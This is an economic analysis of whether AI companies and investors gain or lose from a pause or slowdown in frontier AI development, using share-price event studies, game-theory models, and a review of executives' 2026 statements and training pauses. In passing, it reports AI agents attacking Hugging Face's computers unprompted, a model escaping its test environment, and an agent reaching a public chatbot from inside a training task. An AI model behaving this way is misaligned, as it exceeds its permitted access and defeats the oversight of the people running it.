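Share prices are a rough check on this ranking. AI shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development. The table's figures come from Reuters, The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* and the L.A. Times. Only the L.A. Times figures in the last column cover the whole day, and they are probably closing moves.

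| Share or index | Change while markets were open (%) | Change over the day (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −13.2 at its lowest | −11 |
| Lam Research | −8 | – |
| Applied Materials | −7 | – |
| Micron | −6.7 | – |
| ASML | −6.7 | – |
| Intel | −5.6 | −6 |
| AMD | −5.0 to −5.6 | −4 |
| Nvidia | −3.2 to −3.5 | −3 |
| Amazon | −1 to −1.4 | – |
| Meta | +2 in one report, −1.4 in another | – |
| Alphabet | +2 | – |
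| Workday | +3.2 | – |
| Adobe | +3.6 | – |
| ServiceNow | +3.8 | – |
| Philadelphia chip index | −6 | – |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.0 | – |
| S&P 500 | −0.6 | – |

The two reports on Meta may both be right, since shares often change direction during a morning, but neither shows how the stock closed.

The share price moves broadly fit the exposures described above. Shares in companies that make equipment for chip factories fell more than Nvidia's, and Nvidia's fell more than Amazon's. Suppliers of power equipment, which also depend on new data centres, fell too, with Bloom Energy losing 8.9 per cent and GE Vernova 7.6 per cent. Shares in software companies rose. Investors had worried that AI would take over these companies' business, and a slowdown would give the companies more time.

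To judge whether the essay caused these moves, economists would use an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market and treat the remainder on the day of the news as the effect of the news. In symbols, the abnormal return is

R − (α + βM),

where R is the share's return that day and M the market's. The researcher estimates α and β from earlier trading. If Nvidia usually moved 1.5 times as much as the market, with an α of zero (both invented), the S&P 500's fall of 0.64 per cent early that morning would explain a fall of about 1 per cent in Nvidia. That leaves an abnormal return of about −2.2 per cent out of −3.2. The true effect may have been larger, because Nvidia is a big part of the S&P 500 and pulled the index down with it.

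The researcher then asks whether a move of that size is unusual for the share. Chip shares often swing widely. Reuters reported that the chip index's 6 per cent drop would be its worst since 1 July if it lasted, so the index had fallen about as far in one day less than 11 weeks earlier. Comparing many companies adds little certainty, because the same news reached all of them on the same day, which makes their moves closer to one observation than to a dozen.

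Other things affected prices that day. Traders saw a nearly 89 per cent chance that the US central bank would raise interest rates later in the week. Inflation had accelerated, and oil rose about 4 per cent on Monday alone. Higher rates reduce the value of distant profits, so they can hurt technology shares even when nothing has changed in AI. But they are unlikely to be the main explanation, because rising rates would normally hurt software companies too, and seven of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose that morning.

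OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 is harder to separate from the call for a slowdown, because Sam Altman gave safety as a reason for the delay and investors received both pieces of news together. The decision probably explains part of the large fall in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest shareholders, since SoftBank may have to wait longer to sell its OpenAI shares, like the venture fund in the example.

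Even a clean estimate of the fall in a company's share price would not by itself show how much more likely investors thought a slowdown had become. The fall roughly equals the increase in the chance of a slowdown multiplied by the loss it would cause. If investors thought a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by 30 per cent, a 3 per cent fall means they raised the chance of one by 10 percentage points. If they thought it would reduce it by only 10 per cent, the same fall means they raised the chance by 30 points.

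Many investors doubted that a slowdown would happen. According to The Straits Times, Deutsche Bank called a lasting decline in AI investment unlikely because companies would probably not step back while their rivals pushed ahead. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank thought even a possible delay could lead investors to sell, because share prices reflected expectations of "a relentless pace of technological progress".

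None of this shows how much a permanent ban would cost investors. Amodei had asked for slower development rather than a ban, and Sanders and Casar had already announced their plan for a ban. If investors thought the chance of a ban was close to zero both before and after the weekend, the prospect of one would not have moved share prices, however much it might cost. A better test would be how share prices moved on a day when a ban suddenly became much more likely.

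By 19 November the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That fall began about three weeks after the sell-off. Investors worried that a Democratic Congress would regulate AI more strictly, but they had other reasons to sell, including fears of an AI bubble and, in November, the loss of Nvidia's chief executive. Share indexes do not show how much of the fall was due to the worry about regulation.

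Anthropic's shares nevertheless closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17 per cent above the sale price. About half of the institutions that asked for shares in the sale had received none, which probably helped push up the price. Even at the sale price, investors valued the company about 45 per cent more highly than in May, before its chief executive called for slower development. Its revenue had grown a great deal in the meantime, so buyers may have expected some kind of slowdown and judged that Anthropic could withstand it.

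## When a company gains from a pause that binds its rivals

A company could survive a pause without wanting one. The fourth premise, that some companies lose little from a shared pause or gain from it, covers three positions. A company tolerates a pause if it expects to lose money but doesn't think the loss is worth a fight. It prefers a shared pause if it thinks racing would be worse, perhaps because a race might end in a catastrophe that ruins everyone. It profits from a pause if it would earn more with one than without, even with no danger of catastrophe. Executives in any of these positions might tell a reporter that they support a pause, but a company that merely tolerates one will spend nothing to get it, and a company that profits will want it extended.

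### Stopping alone and stopping together

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to stop or continue training new models. The table shows invented figures for what one company would be worth, in billions of dollars, after each combination of choices. The same figures apply to its rival.

| This company | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 700 | 700 |
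| Races | Stops | 800 | 650 |
| Races | Races | 600 | 600 |
| Stops | Races | 400 | 400 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 800 instead of 700 if the rival stops, and 600 instead of 400 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 600 each, although they would get 700 each if both stopped. A company in this position can refuse to stop alone and still sincerely want a law that stops everyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the outcome in the bottom row, where a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while the world becomes no safer.

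The assurance game changes only the payoff from racing alone, which falls from 800 to 650, perhaps because a lone racer could still cause a catastrophe that would destroy it too. The company now wants to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races. On these figures, though, stopping is the better choice only if the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to stop as well.

The two games need different enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company gains $100bn by breaking a promise to stop, so the expected penalty has to exceed $100bn. If inspectors catch only half of all violators, the penalty itself has to exceed $200bn. No ordinary fine is that large, so a government would have to threaten something like the loss of a company's chips or its licence to operate. In the assurance game, no company gains by continuing after its rival has stopped, so the companies mainly need a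 common starting date and inspectors who can quickly confirm that the others have complied.

A company's public statements don't show which game it is in. Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if others paused too. A chief executive in an assurance game would say this, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, because his company would gain if its rivals believed him and stopped.

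In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when profit-seeking companies would hold back without government intervention. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between a full stop and a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of the risk the firms would run by racing.

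If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level, with safety research keeping up, both prefer racing to a joint pause. If λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is unstable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these values, either racing or restraint can last. Both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone, as in the assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a firm with a small lead whose rival always races earns about 1.5 per cent less by slowing down than by racing.

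These results assume that each firm can see its rival's progress immediately. If firms keep new models secret until release, one can build a lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that in much of the middle range, restraint breaks down once the delay in seeing a rival's progress is long enough, even though both firms would still prefer mutual restraint. Secrecy thus turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could reverse this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that verifying agreements between states makes it harder for a cheat to build a large lead, which reduces the gain from cheating.

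In Fudenberg and Koh's model, impatient firms are also more likely to race, because the worst dangers of a race come later and these firms give them less weight. A developer whose investors want their money back within a few years is therefore less likely to join a pause.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster companies might race than they would jointly choose to. In the model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three. Gan borrows two assumptions from a scenario: that racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, and that the race carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the laboratories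 would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent. Because it relies on borrowed assumptions, the model is not a forecast, but it shows how companies that care only about their own stakes could want a rule that slows them all down by years.

In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. Safety audits that leave companies free to choose their speed do not slow the race. An unusual alternative to penalties would be for every laboratory to publish its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and Gan notes that foreign rivals would also read the findings.

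### Rules that cost rivals more

As Stigler argued, industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. A company may want a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and it can be profitable even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the leading company can then charge more. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the leading company almost nothing. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) adds that the strategy doesn't always require classical market power.

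Their model has one dominant company and many small ones. Suppose a rule raises the small companies' cost of producing one more unit by m. If the dominant company keeps its output unchanged, the market price rises by

m / (1 + ε/((1 − σ)εₛ)),

where σ is the dominant company's market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut back when prices rise, and εₛ measures how strongly small companies expand when prices rise. The rule pays the dominant company if this price increase is larger than the increase in its own average cost.

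In an invented example, a dominant company has 60 per cent of the market, the elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5 and the small companies' elasticity of supply (εₛ) is 1.25. A rule that adds $6 per unit to the small companies' costs raises the price by $3. If the rule also adds $1 per unit to the dominant company's costs, the company gains $2 on every unit it sells. If customers are five times as sensitive to price, the price rises by only $1 and the company gains nothing.

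A testing and inspection regime that cost every AI developer $200m a year would take about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $1bn. The larger company's advantage would be smaller if customers could switch to cheap foreign models that the rule did not cover.

Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains how such rules find political support. Baptists objected to drink and campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the laws shut their legal competitors for the day. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator. As a government economist, he had been surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared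 that he would get rid of them. He concluded that industries want protection from competition, losses and technological change.

Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists fits AI licences and compulsory tests better than a complete pause. Critics of a pause can easily cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and leading developers as the bootleggers, but bootleggers gained from Sunday closing laws because they kept selling. A pause on all frontier training would stop the leaders' main work along with everyone else's. The comparison also doesn't establish motives, since an executive can fear superintelligence and also notice that a rule would help his company. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude", though others had by then applied it to subjects ranging from antitrust to the North American trade agreement.

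Yandle's original article also suggests that such support may not last. Companies turn against rules that once protected them when technology makes the protected business obsolete. He cites the telephone monopoly AT&T, which wanted to enter newer fields that regulation had closed to it. A developer that supported a pause while its models led the market could change its mind if foreign models overtook its own.

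### What a leader might gain

A pause could help a leading developer in three ways. It would save the money the company spends on training to keep up with rivals, it could ease the pressure to cut prices, and it would keep today's best model the best for longer.

In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov of the software company Savvi AI argues that a slowdown would save developers money. Training costs billions, she says, and most business customers don't use the most advanced models, so developers can make more money by selling what they already have. That would appeal to companies preparing to go public. She also expects a slowdown to bring regulation of the Chinese and freely downloadable models that undercut leading developers' prices.

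Her claim about customers seems to conflict with Anthropic's heavy reliance on its newest models for revenue. Both can be true if most customers are small and a few large ones want the newest model. PYMNTS cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the top 1 per cent of businesses account for the vast majority of AI developers' business revenue. In a shared pause, those large customers would have no newer model to move to, so the leader might keep them, though they might buy less than they would without a pause.

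A pause that fixes developers' rankings matters more when those rankings would otherwise change quickly. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes a market in which developers fall behind and recover quickly. OpenAI had reportedly missed its own targets for revenue and users, but its coding model was rapidly catching up with Anthropic's. Several large customers told Axios that they were avoiding long commitments so they could switch suppliers. In such a market, the leader has a lot to gain from a pause, but its nearest rival has a lot to lose. Each developer would want the pause to begin just after it released a strong model, so they might all favour a pause in principle but never agree on when to start it.

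### The followers' complaint

Companies behind the leaders say that a pause would benefit those leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models said that in an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He puts his institute's model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a blanket slowdown arranged in private was "not a neutral safety policy" and would favour the few laboratories with the most computing capacity, capital and customers. Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, advised scepticism towards any company that asks for regulation to protect its own position.

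Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told NPR that locked-out rivals must either sell themselves to a leader or close. Four customers have sued the leading developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

Followers have an interest in making this complaint and leaders in dismissing it, but whether it is right depends on how the pause works. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have let followers catch up, and a private agreement among the leaders could not by itself stop Cohere from training. A law that stopped every company at its current level would preserve the gaps between them. The Sanders–Casar pause is closer to such a law, because its limit of 10²⁵ operations would also stop a follower that needed more operations to match the leaders.

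If a pause allows followers to continue, they could catch up fairly quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leading country stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of those remain to absorb as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Companies share suppliers and hire each other's researchers, so ideas might spread faster between them than between countries. But a company such as Cohere has far less computing capacity than OpenAI, which would slow Cohere down.

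Under the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh find stable, the leader holds back while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. A developer that wants a pause to protect its lead therefore needs a law that stops its followers too.

Such a law becomes harder to enforce over time if computing capacity keeps growing. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that resumed two years later would need less than six, leaving inspectors less time to catch it. A voluntary agreement would stop being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring were half as expensive. A domestic pause could last longer because governments have more power over companies than over each other, but inspectors' time to catch violations would still shrink.

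### Does a pause pay?

The hypothetical company described earlier is worth $843bn, and a two-year pause lowers that by $120bn. Suppose the pause also saves it $11bn a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of at least $11bn a year on computing for purposes other than serving customers.

A company can cut its own training budget at any time, but it may then lose customers to rivals with newer models. The gain from binding rivals therefore includes only the $11bn of spending that the company could not safely cut unless its rivals did too. This saving is worth 11/1.12 + 11/1.12², or about $19bn today. If the company postponed the spending by two years instead of cancelling it, it would save only about $4bn.

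Even with the $19bn, the pause costs the company $102bn. Higher prices could hardly make up the difference in two years, because the company would need another $60bn a year from existing products that now earn $30bn. A lasting advantage more plausibly could, since the pause would pay for itself if it drove out enough followers to raise the leader's existing income permanently by about 40 per cent. Locking out rivals, which Bedoya warned about, is therefore one of the few ways a pause could make a leader with such high hopes richer.

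Without such an advantage, the company could still want the pause because of the danger. It would be worth $741bn with the pause, including the savings, and $843bn without it, but without the pause it might lose everything. A chance of total loss of about 12 per cent would make the two options worth the same. If the pause removed a larger risk than that, shareholders' interests alone would justify it.

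Some people in the industry think the danger is about that large. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, the pause would fall about $17bn short of paying for itself. That calculation counts only the company's money and leaves out the value its managers and shareholders presumably place on their own lives.

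A two-year pause is unlikely to remove the whole danger. If the chance of total loss is 25 per cent without a pause, the pause has to bring it below 15 per cent to be worthwhile. It also has to bind rivals, because if three companies contribute equally to the danger, one that stops alone removes only a third of the danger and loses customers. A company can therefore have good financial reasons to refuse to pause alone but accept a pause that binds its rivals.

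For a company that sees no danger, whether a pause makes money depends on F, the income at stake. A pause of T years costs the company F × (1 − 1.12⁻ᵀ) through delay and saves it (11/0.12) × (1 − 1.12⁻ᵀ). Both amounts share the second factor, so a pause of any length makes money only if F is below 11/0.12, or about $92bn. In the example F is $593bn, more than six times as much. To profit from the pause, the company would have to expect about $15bn a year or less from its future products instead of $100bn.

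### Why a leader might accept a pause but not a ban

A permanent ban on the same training would save the company $11bn a year for ever, which is worth $92bn today. But it would remove all $593bn of future income, leaving the company with a net loss of $501bn, compared with $102bn under the pause. The ban would be worthwhile for shareholders only if it removed about a 59 per cent chance of total loss.

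Suppose the company's managers put the chance of total loss at 25 per cent and think that either limit would remove it. The pause would then leave the company $109bn better off than racing would, and the ban would leave it $291bn worse off. Such managers could campaign for the pause and fight the ban without contradicting themselves. The pause is worth much less to them if they think safety research can't succeed while it lasts, because they would then expect the danger to return when training resumes.

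The savings also depend on what the ban covers. If it forbids only superintelligence, as the permanent half of the Sanders–Casar bill does, developers can keep competing to train better models within the limit. The company would then save little and could lose nearly all of the $593bn.

### The company that expects to lose the race

The $92bn threshold applies to both a pause and a ban of the same scope. Below it, a company gains from either, but more from the ban because it lasts longer. A company with strong current products and little hope of building superintelligence first could be in this position.

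Suppose the company has the same existing business as before but only a 10 per cent chance of winning the $100bn a year, and that losers get nothing. Its F is then $59bn, and it gains about $7bn from a two-year pause and $32bn from a ban. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that a rival's superintelligence would wipe out its existing income from year four, the gain rises to $25bn from the pause and $121bn from the ban. This company should prefer the ban, contrary to the usual claim. Even a narrow ban that saved it no training costs would leave it about $30bn better off, because its existing products would be safe.

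The exception disappears if the company is more optimistic about winning. If its existing income is not under threat, it loses from both limits once it puts its chance of winning above about 15 per cent. The 50 per cent threat raises that figure to about 30 per cent. Managers who have spent years and billions on a race may not admit to odds that low, and investors who bought shares hoping for a win would not want them to.

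The clearest candidates to gain from a pause are therefore outside the race to build superintelligence, such as the software companies whose shares rose during the September sell-off. They have large businesses that superintelligence could replace and little prospect of building it themselves. A follower such as Cohere may have equally poor odds, but its current business is too small to be worth preserving as it is, and a pause could take away its chance to improve. A frontier developer would be a candidate only if it had given up hope of winning.

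## What companies and investors have said and done about slowing down

A frontier developer with high hopes for superintelligence has a financial reason to want a shared pause only if it fears a catastrophe or expects the pause to drive out rivals. In 2026 the leaders of several such companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Nearly all of them asked for a slowdown, but most of their offers depended on what their rivals did.

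### Earlier promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, and it appears never to have decided that one did.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

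Four months later Anthropic proposed a law that would require outside testing and let a government agency block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In the terms used here, that is a conditional prohibition on individual models. The plan would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500m from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. Critics discussed a slowdown pledge from Anthropic the same month, which applied only if every rival made the same pledge, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by a software developer.

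### The July letter and the September essay

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed the letter.

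The letter called for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, so the two companies could endorse it without giving anything up at the time. But an executive worried about a ban might have refused, since the same tools could help enforce one.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, but he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

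Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders with permanent, employee-like access who check a company's safety practices and report incidents. Frontier developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would help where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

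According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. A checkpoint stops only the models that fail it, so how much it sets a developer back depends on how the developer's safety work compares with its rivals'.

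Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted tighter limits on chip exports and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. It objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, the way satellites can count missiles, because a data centre that is training a successor looks just like one that is answering questions. Amodei's plan includes a complete stop as a possibility, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that he considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

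### Replies from rivals and investors

Sam Altman had already told employees at a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), published the day before Amodei's essay. After the essay, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

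Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed Amodei's plan. That seems fair, since the only concrete promise in these replies was Altman's, and evaluators slow a company down only if someone acts on what they find. In October, Altman described to his staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

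Microsoft's position is harder to classify. Two days after the essay, its AI division published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist shutdown, exceed their authority, adopt goals of their own or hide their reasoning from human auditors. The code limits how models behave but not how fast Microsoft develops them. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have both embraced open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Most of the best open-weight models come from China. Olson expects that China would refuse to join a slowdown, and that Washington might then restrict Chinese models that many American businesses use to save money.

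Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented more directly, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example suggests that he accepts delays a company chooses for itself.

The investors who objected talked mostly about power. Gavin Baker, a prominent technology investor, did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". He was sure Amodei was sincere but thought Amodei's proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley and David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, had warned repeatedly that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could keep those companies ahead. Olson found the same distrust among people who agreed that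 AI needed oversight.

These objections do not fit the simple argument that investors resist limits because limits delay their income. Investors who back a developer trailing Anthropic and OpenAI, or who want cheap models for their companies, could lose more from a slowdown that favours those two than from one that treats everyone alike. Investors may also avoid complaining in public about their returns, so their stated reasons are only a rough guide to what worries them.

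Amodei wanted the US and Chinese governments to cooperate, but both refused. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and that China's leadership dismissed the essay as a Cold War playbook. As long as both governments refuse, a chief executive takes little risk by offering to slow down if everyone else does.

### Which limits they accept

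Both leading developers set out their positions in more detail on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build AI safely.

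Anthropic's CEO proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a power for officials to block the training or release of a model that lacks the safeguards its capabilities call for, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

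The speed limit applies to self-improvement, which Mowshowitz sees as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Amodei was now asking Congress to slow self-improvement across the whole industry and to keep people involved in it. A wait delays the income from self-improvement but leaves most of it intact, so it is the sort of limit a company in Anthropic's position would find easiest to accept.

A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They want a cap on how far AI may exceed human abilities, because even a perfectly aligned system (one that does what people intend) might escape control if nobody could understand it. Developers would also have to prove they had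 adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

Of all these statements, OpenAI's comes closest to accepting a prohibition on superintelligence. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposed cap could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and that OpenAI did not say who would enforce it or what role governments would play. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their scores and that the measure misses some improvements. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

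| Type of limit | Who has accepted it, and on what terms |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | None of these companies' leaders |
| Conditional prohibition | Amodei, for models without adequate safeguards; Altman and Brockman, for each capability threshold and for AI above a cap |
| Pause | Hassabis, if other companies and countries pause too; Altman has discussed one shared with rivals; Amodei rejects one now but lists a full pause as a possible agreement with China |
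| Slowdown | Amodei and Altman; Hassabis and Musk in general terms |

None of the executives or investors discussed here appears to have opposed the Sanders–Casar bill by name either. Amodei's sentence about stopping does not settle what he thinks of the bill's permanent half, because a ban on superintelligence alone would let most AI development continue. Representative Casar responded to the November essay by promoting his bill again and saying "Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Since the bill is unlikely to pass, the companies' silence is only weak evidence that they would tolerate a ban.

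Amodei has also not said clearly whether he would want a pause that bound everyone, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would like him to. A worldwide pause that inspectors could verify would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but not his other two reasons against pausing. If those two are enough on their own, he would not want even a joint pause, whereas the companies in the two games described earlier would.

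### What the companies did with their own training

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks, while the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after that run started.

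The September pause was broader. OpenAI suspended both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models after one of its agents reached a public chatbot service from inside a training task, one of a series of security incidents. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By 30 November it was citing the pause as a past decision that had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It is unclear exactly when the affected training resumed.

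Anthropic's interruptions were mostly narrower. In August it paused some riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It later delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the safeguards are not ready. The company says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more.

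Sales and small-scale research continued throughout. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released one new model ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But Anthropic held back the general release of some newer models while it improved their protections against misuse.

A delay of this length costs much less than the pauses considered earlier. If all the income at stake for the invented company arrived six weeks late, the company would lose about $7.7bn, compared with $120bn under a two-year pause. The cost to Anthropic could be higher, because its rivals did not have to wait, or lower, because a late start to pretraining need not delay every later product. Investors showed no alarm, and Anthropic's shares rose on the morning of the announcement.

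Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to 12 to 18 months. The actual delay may be shorter, because a company can use its previous model for research while it waits to use the new one.

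The prospectus explains why Anthropic's steps are so small. It warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will admit evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will take the other pacing measures only if the whole industry does. The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. Anyone who had read the risk factors therefore already knew at least part of what Amodei announced about the delay on 30 November.

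Shareholders could not easily have prevented a longer delay. Anthropic's founders largely control the company through a special class of shares, and together with its employees they can overrule the trust meant to guard its mission. This weakens Rosenbacke and colleagues' argument that investors will not let companies slow down. Anthropic still needs to raise money and keep its customers, but its founders are freer to accept lower profits than the managers of most listed companies.

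### Sincere or self-interested

These executives may sincerely believe that a race could end in disaster and be unable to end it alone, or they may want to protect a lead, impress investors or shift attention from their own accidents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30trn market. OpenAI was short of computing capacity the week Altman discussed a pause. Heavy use of Astra had forced it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and a company in that position gives up less by training less.

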